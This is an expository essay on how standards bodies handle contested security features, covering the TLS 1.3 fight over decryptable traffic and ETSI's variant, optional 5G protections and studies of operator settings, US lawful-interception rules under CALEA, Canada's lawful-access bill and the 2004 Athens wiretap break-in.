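The Transport Layer Security protocol (TLS) encrypts most web traffic. In older versions, a server could use one long-term key to set up all its connections, and anyone with a copy of that key could decrypt recorded traffic later. Banks relied on this inside their own data centres, where they copied traffic and decrypted it to detect fraud, trace faults and satisfy auditors.

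In TLS 1.3, the IETF's working group dropped a key-exchange method that let anyone who stole a server's long-term key decrypt past conversations. To prevent this, each connection would use a fresh key that the server could then delete, a protection called forward secrecy. In September 2016 a representative of BITS, the technology arm of a US banking association, wrote to the group's mailing list asking it to keep the old method. The cryptographer Kenny Paterson replied no and added that the banks were late.

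The banks had a reasonable case. They owned the servers and the network, and they argued that losing this access would leave companies on older versions of TLS or push them towards monitoring boxes that decrypt traffic midway. Opponents answered that nobody could confine such a feature to data centres, and that governments could demand its use on public websites, where visitors could not detect it. Banks could keep records on the servers themselves, though at a higher cost. Supporters of access proposed two more drafts, the second of which would have required the client's consent as well as the server's. Participants at the London meeting in March 2018 reached no consensus for it, and the IETF published TLS 1.3 that August without any such feature.

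The arguments in this dispute were public, and the objection to the banks' position was technical. But the group was not neutral. Browser makers, who had no data centre auditors to satisfy, were well represented, and one of their engineers edited the specification.

ETSI published a variant that October. To agree on a key in TLS 1.3, the client picks a secret number *c* and sends gᶜ, the server picks *s* and sends gˢ, and each combines its own secret with the other's message to compute the same value, gᶜˢ. Normally the server picks a new *s* for each connection. In ETSI's version, it keeps the same *s* and gives a copy to the monitoring equipment, which can read gᶜ from the traffic and compute the shared value. An ordinary browser can connect to such a server without detecting anything unusual.

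ETSI first called the banks' variant eTLS. The IETF objected that the name would mislead people into thinking it was a form of TLS, and ETSI renamed it Enterprise Transport Security in 2019. A public database of software vulnerabilities lists the protocol because it lacks forward secrecy. The IETF's refusal meant that TLS 1.3 did not change and the variant lost the TLS name, but the banks' side still got a published specification from a body that the EU recognises, which a company can cite to its auditors and suppliers.

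Economists call this forum shopping. It does not always weaken security, and governments have used it as well as companies. When the IETF declined in 2000 to design its protocols for wiretapping, for instance, that work continued at ETSI and elsewhere. Even more bodies can set agent standards, including ISO/IEC, the ITU and the Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after MCP and lets each of its eight top-paying members appoint a board member. A supplier that fails to block a mandatory approval step in one body can seek a weaker version in another. Customers and regulators can make that pointless by naming the exact standard they will accept.

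## Security features that must be built but need not be used

A company that cannot keep a security feature out of a standard can still press for it to be optional. The usual compromise in telecoms is to make a feature mandatory to support but optional to use. Manufacturers must build it into their equipment, but network operators may leave it switched off. 5G has two important features of this kind. One detects tampering with a customer's data between the phone and the network, and the other hides the customer's identity from eavesdroppers. Researchers have checked both on working networks, so there is good evidence of how operators treat optional security features.

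### Detecting altered data

Encryption hides a message, but it does not always stop someone from changing it. Mobile networks encrypt data by combining each bit of the message with one bit of a secret keystream. The operation is called exclusive or (written ⊕) and gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose a phone encrypts the message *p* with the keystream *k*, and an attacker who can guess *p* wants the network to receive *q* instead. The attacker intercepts the encrypted message and combines it with *p* ⊕ *q*:

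(p ⊕ k) ⊕ (p ⊕ q) = q ⊕ k

The network removes the keystream and reads *q*. The attacker never needed to know *k*.

Parts of a message are often easy to guess. For example, a phone finds a website's network address by sending a request to a DNS server, and most of an operator's customers use the same few servers, so the server's address is easy to guess. An attacker who changes that address in the request can redirect it to a false server, which can then send the phone to a false website. *BigMac* (Heijligenberg, Knips and colleagues, 2023) gives this attack, called DNS spoofing, as an example of what integrity protection prevents.

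With integrity protection, the sender uses a secret key to compute a short tag from the message and attaches it. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the tags differ. An attacker without the key would have to guess the tag.

4G gave this protection to signalling, the control messages that set up and manage a connection, but not to user data. *5GMap*, by Paci, Chiacchia and Bianchi, says 3GPP left user data out deliberately, mainly because of the extra load on the radio link. It suggests that practical attacks on 4G contributed to the change in 5G.

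In 3GPP's 5G security specification, TS 33.501, *Security requirements and features* says that phones "shall support integrity protection and replay protection of user data" at any data rate they can reach, but that this protection "is optional to use". The same rules apply to base stations. For signalling, however, using integrity protection is mandatory, with a few exceptions.

The network operator decides whether to use the protection. A function in the core network sends the base station a policy, which the base station may not override. The phone switches protection on only when the base station signals it to, so customers cannot turn it on themselves.

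### What the tag costs

In a note to the requirement, 3GPP says that integrity protection makes packets larger and increases the processing load at both ends. It adds a 32-bit (4-byte) tag to each packet, which increases the size of a 1,400-byte packet, typical of a download, by about 0.3% and that of a 40-byte packet by 10%. A phone that downloads a file also sends back acknowledgements of about 40 bytes. With one acknowledgement for every two large packets, total traffic grows by 12 bytes in 2,840, or about 0.4%. Traffic from a sensor that sends only very short readings would grow by close to 10%.

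Heijligenberg and colleagues first timed the three standard integrity algorithms in unoptimised software on a laptop processor. For the largest permitted packet, the slowest algorithm took 849 microseconds and the fastest took 30. They then connected a recent phone to a commercial-quality 5G test network and sent 10,000 test messages in each configuration. Integrity protection increased the delay slightly and had little or no effect on download speed. The added delay was about the same for all three algorithms despite the large differences in their speed, and the researchers acknowledge that it could be an artefact of their setup.

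They could not determine how much battery the tags used, because they could not separate the tags' effect from everything else the phone was doing. They also did not test a base station serving hundreds of phones, where the operator would pay for the extra processing. On this evidence, the argument about overhead is weak for ordinary phone use and unresolved for batteries and busy base stations. But operators have a commercial reason to be cautious because, as Heijligenberg and colleagues point out, speed helps to sell 5G, while customers cannot see that integrity protection is missing.

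### Concealing the subscriber's identity

Every mobile subscription has a permanent identifier, stored on the SIM card. In 4G and earlier systems, a phone sends this identifier unencrypted if the network requests it. An IMSI catcher exploits this by posing as a base station and requesting the identifier from every phone nearby. Whoever operates it can learn who is present and recognise the same people elsewhere.

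5G can replace the permanent identifier with an encrypted version, the Subscription Concealed Identifier (SUCI). The encryption uses the same kind of key agreement as TLS, and the operator stores its public key on its customers' SIM cards. The phone generates a new secret whenever it has to identify itself, so two concealed identifiers from the same phone look unrelated, and only the operator can decrypt them. The codes for the customer's country and operator stay readable because a foreign network needs them to contact the right operator.

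The specification also defines a "null scheme" for producing a SUCI. According to 3GPP's *Null-scheme*, it "returns the same output as the input" and "provides no privacy protection". Every phone must support it, and must use it if the operator has not put a public key on the SIM card. An operator may also choose the null scheme. The phone then sends a correctly formatted SUCI in which the identifier is not concealed, and a tester who only checked that the phone had sent a SUCI would pass it. An agent standard could have the same gap if it required an approval step but did not say who or what may approve. A company could then use a script that approves every payment.

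Even the general rule against sending the permanent identifier in clear text is only a recommendation, because it is worded as "should not". *Demystifying Privacy in 5G Stand Alone Networks* (Eleftherakis, Otim and colleagues, 2024) cites the same clause for the claim that the identifier "must never" be sent that way outside emergencies. If specialists can read "should" as "must", customers and regulators are likely to do so too.

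### What operators switched on

Many 5G networks are "non-standalone", meaning that they attach 5G radio equipment to a 4G core network. These networks cannot offer SUCI. Only operators of "standalone" networks, which have their own 5G core, can choose whether to enable it.

The first measurement covered standalone networks in Beijing. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Deployment of 5G Security Enhancement*, put SIM cards from three Chinese operators into a Samsung phone and recorded its signalling three times a day for three days. Each session included about 30 registrations, 20 text messages and five calls. None of the operators used integrity protection for user data, and all three used the null scheme. Encrypting user data on the radio link is also optional, and only one operator did it.

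All three operators did use integrity protection for signalling, which the standard makes mandatory, so they had the necessary algorithms and equipment. Nie and colleagues checked ten protections at each operator, five optional and five mandatory. The optional ones were on in 5 of 15 cases and the mandatory ones in 10 of 15. Making a protection mandatory therefore helped, but did not guarantee its use. For example, none of the operators replaced a phone's temporary identifier after the phone responded to an incoming message, although the standard requires this.

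*European 5G Security in the Wild* (Lasierra, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues, 2023) examined signalling recorded from two operators in six Spanish cities. Every network was non-standalone. The phone sent its permanent identifier in clear text. User data had no integrity protection, though it was encrypted wherever the researchers found a 5G data connection.

Eleftherakis and colleagues found better results a year later on four private networks run by one large operator in a Spanish city. The three standalone networks concealed the subscriber's identity, but the non-standalone one did not. All four used null encryption for radio signalling. This is another permitted option, and it can help an attacker track a phone.

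Evidence from Italy, mostly on 4G, shows operators using options in the same way. Paci and colleagues connected to three of the country's four main operators with software that imitates a phone. They varied the algorithms that the software listed as supported and observed which ones the network selected. Two of the operators had configured only null encryption for signalling between the phone and the core network, as the standard allows.

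The most recent study, *5G-Shark* (Lasierra, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues, 2026), is also the most encouraging. The researchers tested their own devices on three commercial operators, two of which had standalone 5G in the area. Those two concealed the identity in every case except one, in which a phone with a 2010 SIM card sent it in clear text. The researchers found no sign that operators were using the null scheme on a large scale.

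| Networks tested | Subscriber's identity | Integrity of user data |
|---|---|---|
| Three Chinese operators, standalone, 2022 | Null scheme at all three | Off at all three |
| Two operators in Spain, non-standalone, 2023 | In clear text | Absent |
| One operator's private networks in Spain, 2024 | Concealed on three standalone networks, in clear text on the non-standalone one | Not measured |
| Three commercial operators, 2026 | Concealed on both standalone networks, except with one old SIM; in clear text on non-standalone | Not measured |

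These studies covered different operators, so they do not show that any one operator changed its settings. But the results suggest that SUCI is spreading among standalone networks even though it is optional. There is no similar evidence that user-data integrity is spreading, but the two later studies were not designed to test it.

Many customers still have no access to SUCI. Three of the seven devices in the 2026 study, including an iPhone 13 Pro, worked on a standalone network in the laboratory but could not connect to either commercial one because they did not support those networks' frequencies. They had to use non-standalone 5G, where every device tested revealed its identity.

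An attacker may not need the permanent identifier. The network also gives each phone a temporary one, and Lasierra and colleagues collected 3,742 of these. One operator's standalone network assigned them in such small steps that 96% of consecutive values were close enough to link, compared with 7% at another operator that chose them at random. The researchers describe the stronger ways of generating these identifiers as optional too.

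None of these studies names a North American network. Standalone 5G launched later there, which limited the use of SUCI regardless of the settings operators preferred. T-Mobile launched a nationwide standalone network in 2020, and AT&T and Verizon followed five years later, according to Fierce Network's *AT&T makes it official*. GSA's *5G StandAlone December 2025* (2025) counts 181 operators in 73 countries investing in public standalone networks, so many more operators will soon have to decide whether to use SUCI.

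### NIST's advice to operators

In March 2026 NIST published *Protecting Subscriber Identifiers with Subscription Concealed Identifier (SUCI)* (Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2026), which urges operators to switch SUCI on. The paper explains that equipment must support the feature but that operators need not use it, and asks them to "carefully evaluate the risks of not enabling this critical capability". It advises them to confirm that their suppliers support SUCI, that they have enabled it on the network, that their customers' SIM cards hold the necessary information, and that they are not using the null scheme.

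The researchers tested the possible SUCI settings on a laboratory 5G network. With SUCI disabled, or enabled with the null scheme, they could read the subscriber's number in the captured messages. With a real encryption scheme, they saw only ciphertext. An operator could run the same test on its own network in about an afternoon, so SUCI is a good example of a feature whose use, and not just its presence, is easy to verify.

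In 2021 an advisory council to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had already recommended that US operators use SUCI and avoid the null scheme, except for emergency requests from devices unknown to the operator. NIST was still giving the same advice five years later, which shows the limits of voluntary advice, although the paper does not say how many US operators had already followed it.

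### Why committees write options

Making a feature optional to use is often the easiest way for a committee to settle a dispute before it causes a requirement to miss a release. Supporters get the feature built into every phone and base station, and objectors don't have to run it. User-data integrity probably followed this pattern. Heijligenberg and colleagues cite a 3GPP mailing-list discussion from 2020 as evidence that operators and manufacturers were worried about delay, speed and power consumption.

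The compromise can be hard to spot in the finished text. Paci and colleagues repeat an example that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found in the 5G specification. The specification says that a base station "shall support" encryption and integrity protection for user data sent between its two parts, which can be in different places. A note below says that the operator can turn either protection off.

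Some options also exist because national laws differ. 3GPP writes one set of specifications for the whole world, but some countries restrict encryption, so TS 33.501 says that networks should use encryption "whenever regulations permit". For emergency calls, some countries require networks to connect callers they cannot identify, and others forbid it.

Old equipment also leaves some identities exposed. A SIM card made before 5G has no public key for concealing an identity, so without the null scheme its owner would need a new card to use a standalone network. In the 2026 study, the phone with the 2010 SIM card revealed its identity on a network that otherwise concealed identities.

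Finally, when a protection is optional, the operator decides whether to pay for it but bears only a small part of the harm from leaving it off. Suppose a protection costs an operator €1 million a year and prevents €5 million of fraud against its customers, of which €200,000 would reach the operator as refunds and lost business. The operator gains €800,000 by leaving the protection off, while its customers lose €4.8 million. Customers cannot see the settings, so they cannot compare networks, and competition does not correct the problem. Paci and colleagues built their tool partly to let technically skilled customers check for themselves.

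Paci and colleagues suspect that security features are disabled more often through mistakes and misread standards than by deliberate decision, so self-interest does not explain every case. This is another argument against making features optional, because each option gives engineers another setting to get wrong. It also suggests that a safe default would help even if operators could change it.

### When an option is justified

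Emergency calls are the clearest case for flexibility. A phone without a valid SIM card shares no secret key with the network, so a rule requiring integrity protection for every call would block someone trying to reach an ambulance. 3GPP allows the null integrity algorithm for signalling only in unauthenticated emergency sessions, and operators must disable it where the law does not require them to accept such calls. The FCC's advisers proposed a similar exception for the null scheme. Emergency calls justify a narrow exception of this kind, but not letting an operator leave a protection off for everyone.

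The argument from weak devices holds for some equipment. A tag would add the most relative overhead for a battery-powered sensor that sends a few bytes at a time, and the sensor's readings may be worth little to an attacker. But 5G phones already have to support integrity protection at full speed, so a committee could exempt a defined class of small devices and require phones to use the protection. HTTPS already detects changes to most web pages, so operators can also argue that the tag adds less than it once did, but HTTPS does not cover all of a phone's traffic.

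Staged roll-out is a better reason to make using a feature optional. If all new equipment must contain the feature, an operator can turn it on later by changing settings and, for SUCI, updating SIM cards. Requiring concealment from the first day would have shut out customers with old cards or kept some operators on 4G for longer. The spread of SUCI since 2022 fits this reasoning fairly well.

However, a staged roll-out needs a date when use becomes mandatory, and 3GPP never set one. Nie and colleagues asked 3GPP in 2022 to make the use of both SUCI and user-data integrity mandatory. Both were still optional in Release 18, which 3GPP froze in 2024. *SoK* (Eleftherakis, Giustiniano and Kourtellis, 2024), a survey that extends to Release 19, still lists SUCI's optional status among the limits of 5G security.

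AI agents have less need for a long transition, but security features are still being made optional in their protocols. MCP, for example, makes authorisation optional. A standard for the invoice agent could reasonably give companies six months to connect an approval step to an old accounting system. After that, it could require the step to be on by default and any company that turns it off to record who did so and why.

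## Lawful interception: a legal duty met by an industry standard

The law in most Western democracies requires mobile operators to be able to intercept their customers' calls, whereas concealing customers' identities from eavesdroppers is usually optional. The best-documented example of such a duty is in the United States, where Congress imposed it in 1994 and left the telecoms industry to write the standard for meeting it.

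Congress acted because digital networks had made wiretapping harder. According to the D.C. Circuit's appeal ruling on the law, *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000), the FBI reported 183 cases in which technical obstacles had kept investigators from fully carrying out authorised surveillance. Most of the obstacles came from mobile networks that could handle only a few interceptions at once, and from features such as call forwarding and speed dialling.

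### Four duties and no blueprint

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) applies once an agency has a court order or other legal authorisation. The Federal Communications Commission's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1999), an order implementing the law, lists four things that a carrier's equipment must be able to do:

- isolate the target's communications and let the government intercept them;
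- give the government "call-identifying information", meaning signals that identify the origin, direction, destination or termination of a communication, if the carrier can reasonably obtain it;
- deliver both in an acceptable form to a location away from the carrier's premises;
- do all this unobtrusively, and protect the privacy and security of communications that the agency has no authority to intercept.

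CALEA does not specify how carriers must meet its four duties, and it gives police no power to dictate the design of equipment or services. Carriers and manufacturers can write a standard through an industry association. Under the law's safe harbour, anyone who follows a publicly available standard of this kind counts as complying. A carrier may instead meet the duties in its own way, but it must defend its solution if an agency challenges it.

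A government agency "or any other person" who believes the standard is deficient can petition the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, to set requirements by rule. The FCC's rules must meet the four duties by cost-effective methods, protect privacy, keep costs down for residential customers, encourage new technology and allow a reasonable time for compliance. A court can fine a carrier that does not comply up to $10,000 a day.

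Congress also excluded "information services" such as email from CALEA, and the law requires a carrier to decrypt a message only if the carrier supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it.

### The FBI's nine missing capabilities

A subcommittee of the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA) wrote the standard, J-STD-025, between 1995 and 1997. Law enforcement agencies could vote on the subcommittee alongside carriers and manufacturers, and the FBI negotiated with the industry at length. But the FBI did not get everything it wanted, and in 1998 the FCC sought comments on two opposing sets of complaints about the standard.

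The FBI and the Justice Department argued that the standard lacked nine capabilities, which became known as the punch list. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a privacy group, argued that the standard went beyond the law by including the location of mobile phones and data sent in packets, as on the internet.

In August 1999 the FCC ruled on these 11 points and left the rest of the standard unchanged. It added six of the FBI's nine items. The costs in the table are the revenue that five manufacturers expected from each item, as a share of the revenue they expected from the original standard.

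| Capability requested by the FBI | Added cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Content of conference calls set up by the target | 4% | Required in 1999 |
| Notice when someone joins, leaves or is put on hold in a conference call | 7% | Required in 1999, vacated in 2000, required again in 2002 |
| The target's use of features such as call forwarding | 4% | Required in 1999, vacated in 2000, required again in 2002 |
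| Signals the network sends to the target, such as a busy tone | 6% | Required in 1999, vacated in 2000, required again in 2002 |
| Timing information that matches call data to content | 2% | Required in 1999 |
| Digits the target dials after a call connects | 13% | Required in 1999, vacated in 2000, required again in 2002 |
| Message confirming that the wiretap is working | | Rejected in 1999 |
| Tone that reveals a failed delivery line | | Rejected in 1999 |
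| Notice when the target's calling features change | | Rejected in 1999 |

The FCC agreed that the three rejected items could be useful, but it read CALEA as requiring carriers to have the interception capability, not to prove continually that it worked. Congress had defined in some detail what a wiretap must deliver, but had not thought to require a check that it was working. Without the first two items, an agency that receives nothing may not know whether the target has stopped making calls or the wiretap has failed.

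The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) kept both items the privacy group wanted removed. It allowed agencies to receive only the cell site in use at the start and end of a call, and refused to extend this to continuous tracking. Packet data was harder because a packet carries addresses and content together, so under J-STD-025 an agency with authority to see only the addresses would also receive the content. The FCC acknowledged "significant privacy concerns" and asked TIA to study the problem, but still required carriers to deliver packet data by September 2001.

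### The appeal and the second order

The privacy groups and the industry both appealed, and the Center for Democracy and Technology joined two industry associations in the same petition. The companies objected mainly to the cost, and the privacy groups to the extra surveillance, but both wanted the court to strike down the same requirements.

In August 2000 the D.C. Circuit vacated four of the six additions. The FCC had not explained why it classed signals such as call-waiting tones and hold signals as the "origin" or "termination" of a call. J-STD-025 defined those terms as telephone numbers, and the FCC had never found that definition deficient. The judges considered this failure particularly serious because Congress had given the industry "the first crack at developing standards", a role that would mean little if the FCC could override a standard without first identifying its deficiencies.

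The court also rejected the FCC's treatment of cost. The manufacturers expected to earn $916 million from the original standard and $414 million from the punch list, while other estimates for the original standard alone ran as high as $4 billion. The FCC had said only that the cost of each addition was "not so exorbitant" as to rule it out. When the judges asked whether a 90% increase would have been too much, the FCC's lawyer called it "a line-drawing exercise". The court put the increase at more than 45%, which seems to cover all nine items. The six that the FCC required come to about 36%, or $330 million. Even at the lower figure, the FCC's reasoning was inadequate, because it had never compared the cost with that of other ways to get the same information.

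The dialled digits raised a privacy problem too. US police need a warrant based on probable cause to listen to calls, but they can get an order to collect the numbers a suspect dials by certifying only that the information is likely to be relevant to an investigation. People also dial bank account numbers, voicemail passwords and prescription numbers after a call connects, and the carrier would have to hand over all these digits under the weaker order. The FCC's lawyer told the court that the agency had addressed privacy "with a little bit of hand wringing and worrying".

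The FCC responded in April 2002 by requiring all four capabilities again, with better explanations. Its new definitions, summarised in the Federal Register (2002), said an origin or a termination could be a "party or place", so a call on hold could terminate at a network switch. The FCC interpreted "cost-effective" as the cheapest way to do a job, and found no satisfactory alternatives to compare. It estimated that even if carriers passed on the whole cost, the one-time charge would average $1.45 per mobile subscriber and $1.20 per residential landline customer.

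On privacy, the FCC conceded that no available technology could separate digits that route a call from digits that are content. It left the courts to decide which kind of order an agency needed to collect the digits, and required carriers to be able to turn digit collection on and off separately.

Deadlines slipped throughout. CALEA's duties took effect in October 1998, but the FCC gave carriers until June 2000 to implement the uncontested parts of J-STD-025. It set a deadline of September 2001 for the six additions, then suspended it for all of them, including the two that nobody had challenged. It finally settled on 30 June 2002, nearly eight years after Congress passed the law, and individual carriers could still apply for extensions. Developing the standard had taken only two or three years, less time than the disputes over what the law required.

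### Broadband before the standards were ready

In 2005 the FCC extended CALEA to broadband providers with their own networks and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary phone system. Five years earlier, the D.C. Circuit had described internet access as outside the law. The FCC relied on a clause covering services that replace a substantial part of local telephone service, and the same court upheld the extension in June 2006.

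The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set a deadline of 14 May 2007, although no standards existed yet for newer kinds of broadband. In its second order, *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2006), it refused to make the deadline depend on finished standards or on a carrier's size. The FCC reasoned that a single date would push everyone to develop solutions, and that staggered dates would encourage criminals to move to networks that were not yet ready.

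The lack of a standard did not excuse a carrier from complying. A carrier that wanted the government to bear the cost had to pay a $5,200 filing fee and show that it had examined every possible solution and that each would cause "significant difficulty or expense". If it succeeded, the Justice Department could either pay or treat it as compliant until the carrier substantially upgraded the equipment. Small carriers could hire a specialist company to run interceptions for them, but remained responsible for the result.

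The order also shows a weakness in the safe harbour. The FCC had noted that any group could apparently publish a document and call it a standard, but it declined to specify which organisations qualified and relied on petitions to expose bad standards. Law enforcement agencies had complained that the existing packet standards were deficient but had not petitioned against any of them, and no commenter identified a specific fault. The FCC therefore left the industry to define "call-identifying information" for the internet, although the term had already caused much trouble for telephones.

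### Following a warrant through a 5G network

3GPP's 5G specification *Lawful Interception (LI) architecture and functions* divides the work of interception among several parts of the network, for example when a court authorises the police to intercept a suspect's phone for 30 days.

The police send the warrant to the operator's **administration function**, which keeps the central record of interceptions and controls whom the rest of the network targets, what it collects and when it stops. In the United States, CALEA also requires an employee or officer of the carrier to take action before an interception inside its switching premises can start, so an agency cannot start one remotely by itself.

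The administration function then sends instructions to the **points of interception**, which sit inside the network's ordinary equipment. One, in the function that registers phones, produces a record when the suspect's phone connects, disconnects or moves, or if it is already connected when interception starts. Another is in the equipment that carries internet traffic. That equipment cannot normally identify which customer a packet belongs to, so the function that manages data sessions has to specify which packets to copy.

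The copies go to a **mediation and delivery function**, which puts them into the agreed format and removes anything the warrant does not cover. If two agencies are investigating the same person, one may be entitled only to call records and the other to the conversations as well. The network can copy the traffic once, and the delivery function sends each agency only what its warrant covers.

The **handover interface** is the boundary between the operator and the agency. It has separate channels for the warrant, for information about communications and for their content. The delivery functions must support a common ETSI format, so an agency does not need different software for every manufacturer's network. Neither the suspect nor unauthorised operator staff must be able to detect the interception.

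Where national law requires lawful interception, the protocol specification for it leaves operators much less discretion than 3GPP's privacy features do. The specification, also from 3GPP, marks every field in a record as mandatory, conditional or optional. When a phone registers, the record must contain the subscriber's permanent identifier, and the location if the network has it.

5G can conceal this identifier on the radio link. 3GPP designed the concealment so that it would not hinder interception, even when a customer travels abroad. The phone and the visited network each use the permanent identifier to calculate their shared keys. If the customer's home operator gave the visited network a false identifier, the keys would not match and the phone could not connect. This makes it technically difficult for the home operator to hide a customer's identity from a foreign network that may have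 to answer a warrant, although the same specifications let an operator expose that identity to eavesdroppers.

### Why the IETF refused

Internet engineers faced the same demand when their protocols began to carry telephone calls. In 1999 the IETF debated, on a mailing list and then at a meeting in Washington, whether to design its protocols to support wiretapping. It decided not to consider wiretapping requirements when writing its standards, and published that policy as *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (RFC 2804) in May 2000, three months before the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

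It expressly took no moral position. One of its reasons was that interception laws differ widely while internet protocols are used everywhere, so a body that covers a single legal system is better placed to design for that system's laws. 3GPP's practice weakens this argument, since 3GPP also writes standards for the whole world and lets each country decide which interception functions to require.

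The IETF's security argument has held up better. Wiretapping features would make protocols more complex, and complexity tends to create flaws that affect everyone, including people who aren't being tapped. The access point also has to be protected from attackers, and the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon has already broken into US carriers' interception systems.

The engineers also doubted that new features would help much. Police could already tap unencrypted internet traffic using existing network equipment, and the IETF saw no engineering way to tap traffic that the two ends had encrypted properly.

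However, the IETF wanted companies to publish any interception mechanisms they built, so that others could look for faults. Cisco described its design in an informational IETF document in 2004. In 2010 Tom Cross, a security researcher at IBM, used that description to show how an attacker might abuse the design.

Wiretapping still came to internet networks after the IETF's refusal, because ETSI and US industry groups continued the work and the FCC set its broadband deadline without the IETF's help. A standards body that declines a government's requirement can protect its own protocols, but it gives up its influence over how others meet that requirement.

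### Canada's voluntary approach

Canada mostly lacks the legal duty, although the standards and equipment exist. *Canada's Legal Framework for Lawful Access*, a chapter of a 2025 special report by the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP), explains that Canada has no law requiring communications companies to keep their networks capable of interception. Every other member of the G7 and of the Five Eyes has such a law, as do all 15 Western democracies that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) surveyed in 2023.

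The only exception is a set of standards that mobile companies must accept to obtain a radio licence. The government last updated them in 1995. They cover mobile voice calls but not email, messaging or satellite services, and not every mobile company fully complies with them. A Canadian court can order a company to hand over information but, as NSICOP's *Lawful Access Challenges* explains, not to provide a technical connection.

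Companies therefore choose their own interception technology, and the RCMP and the intelligence service CSIS have to build a separate solution for each company. These solutions do not transfer easily to other networks. The two agencies negotiate with each company individually and pay most of the development and maintenance costs, including for interceptions by provincial and local police. Some police forces have stopped paying. One company told NSICOP that this broke a tacit agreement under which it had developed new capacity expecting to recover its costs.

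Much of this evidence comes from agencies that wanted a law, and privacy advocates have argued since 2012 that the government never properly demonstrated the problem. But the companies also complained and wanted clear rules on payment. Some thought a legal duty would protect their reputations better than appearing to help the police by choice.

Voluntary cooperation improved after the agencies set up a committee with seven leading companies in 2023. The committee adopted standardisation as a default and the principle that companies should neither profit nor lose from interception. NSICOP reports that the committee's industry co-chair said there had been more cooperation in the following year than in the previous decade. This is encouraging, but it also suggests that there had been little cooperation before.

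The parliamentarians were not persuaded this was enough. NSICOP's *Absence of Intercept Capability Legislation* recommended a law with mandatory technical standards, including for cybersecurity, and a clear decision on who pays. It also said the law should not require companies to decrypt messages.

Canada's Bill C-22 is close to becoming law. The House of Commons passed it on 18 June 2026, according to the Parliament of Canada's *Lawful Access Act, 2026* (2026). The Senate approved it with amendments on 3 December, by 58 votes to 6, so it has returned to the Commons. The Government of Canada's *Backgrounder* (2026) describes imposing the duty either by designating certain companies as "core providers" or by issuing ministerial orders. The government presents this as more targeted than giving whole sectors the same obligations. The approach also gives ministers a larger role than CALEA does,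 and resembles the British system, in which a minister orders individual companies to build the capability.

The Canadian bill's clause on decryption follows CALEA's wording. But the law professor Michael Geist points out in *I Obviously Believe It Can* (2026) that CALEA excludes electronic messaging services, while the bill covers them. The messaging service Signal has told both houses that it would leave Canada rather than compromise its security. Senators voted 49 to 13 against an amendment that would have prevented the government from using this part of the bill to make companies decrypt information or weaken encryption.

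The bill has a safeguard against creating a "systemic vulnerability", a term it had defined to cover only risks based on recognised international technical standards. In a less noticed change, a Senate committee removed that condition (Geist, 2026, *Doubling Down on Metadata*). Under the earlier wording, a real weakness might not have counted until a standards body recognised it. Over the government's opposition, the committee also required every obligation to be necessary and proportionate.

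### What made the duty enforceable

In the United States, the agencies that use interception pressed for it persistently. The FBI joined the committee that wrote J-STD-025, petitioned the FCC when it lost in the committee, and saw the case through the courts. In 2004 it joined the Justice Department and the Drug Enforcement Administration in asking the FCC for rules on packet services, which led to the broadband extension. Because these agencies use the intercepted records, they have a good chance of noticing when a carrier delivers the wrong one. Subscribers whose identities a network leaves exposed have no comparable representative.

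Congress also authorised $500 million to help pay for compliance, mainly for adapting equipment that carriers had installed before 1995. The FBI bought software upgrades from manufacturers on the carriers' behalf and let many carriers install the new features during routine upgrades. By 2002 five manufacturers had put all six additions into one software package, so leaving one out might not have saved a carrier any money. Payment probably reduced resistance, but it does not seem to be essential. New Zealand requires carriers to pay for the capability themselves, while Canadian agencies paid most of the cost and still had gaps in coverage.

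The required output was also fairly precise. A tester can place a call from a phone under a test order, put the other party on hold, and check whether the right message reaches the agency. Progress slowed where the law's terms were vague. The argument over "origin" and "termination" lasted until 2002, even though the industry already knew how to build the features. With packet data, nobody could easily say which part of a packet was call-identifying information, and the FCC was still leaving that question to the industry in 2006.

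Finally, the law applied whether or not the industry agreed on a standard. A maximum fine of $3.65 million a year would not deter a large carrier facing its share of a $916 million upgrade. The deadline and the threat that the FCC would write the requirements itself probably mattered more. Both gave companies a reason to finish a standard, because they preferred the safe harbour to an undefined duty. Canadian companies had access to the same international specifications and similar equipment, but had no such deadline for anything newer than mobile voice calls.

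These conditions helped much less with the privacy half of CALEA's fourth duty. No agency was waiting to receive privacy protections, and J-STD-025 defined no message format for them that a tester could check. Privacy groups could petition the FCC on the same terms as the FBI, but they had no vote on the subcommittee's record comparable to the agencies' and no money for software upgrades. Their clearest gain from the long dispute over the punch list was the separate switch for dialled digits, which a tester can turn off to see whether the digits stop.

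## When interception systems are themselves broken into

Equipment that lets police listen to a suspect's calls can also let intruders listen. Intruders are known to have reached such equipment in Greece in 2004 and in the United States in a campaign disclosed in 2024. These cases show what can go wrong when a standard specifies in detail what an interception system must deliver but includes much less about how to protect it.

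### The Athens wiretaps

In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, someone secretly installed software in three telephone exchanges at Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator. For about seven months the software copied the calls of roughly 100 people to mobile phones the intruders controlled. The targets included the prime minister, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) is the fullest technical account, and is based partly on hundreds of pages of testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee.

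Ericsson, which supplied the exchanges, sold its interception system in two parts. One was inside the exchange and copied calls. The other was an optional management program in which the operator's staff entered each court order. Each part kept its own list of wiretaps, so an audit could compare the lists and find any wiretap without a court order.

Vodafone had received the copying software in a routine upgrade in early 2003 but had not bought the management program. Its exchanges could therefore intercept calls, but it had no list of authorised wiretaps to check the intercepts against. The intruders ran the copying function directly and hid their software from the commands technicians used to inspect the exchanges.

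Vodafone's logs might have recorded the installation, but the company kept them for only five days because it also needed the storage space for billing data. Vodafone found the wiretaps by accident. In January 2005 the intruders updated their software, which stopped some text messages from getting through. Ericsson investigated the failures and reported the unauthorised software to Vodafone in March.

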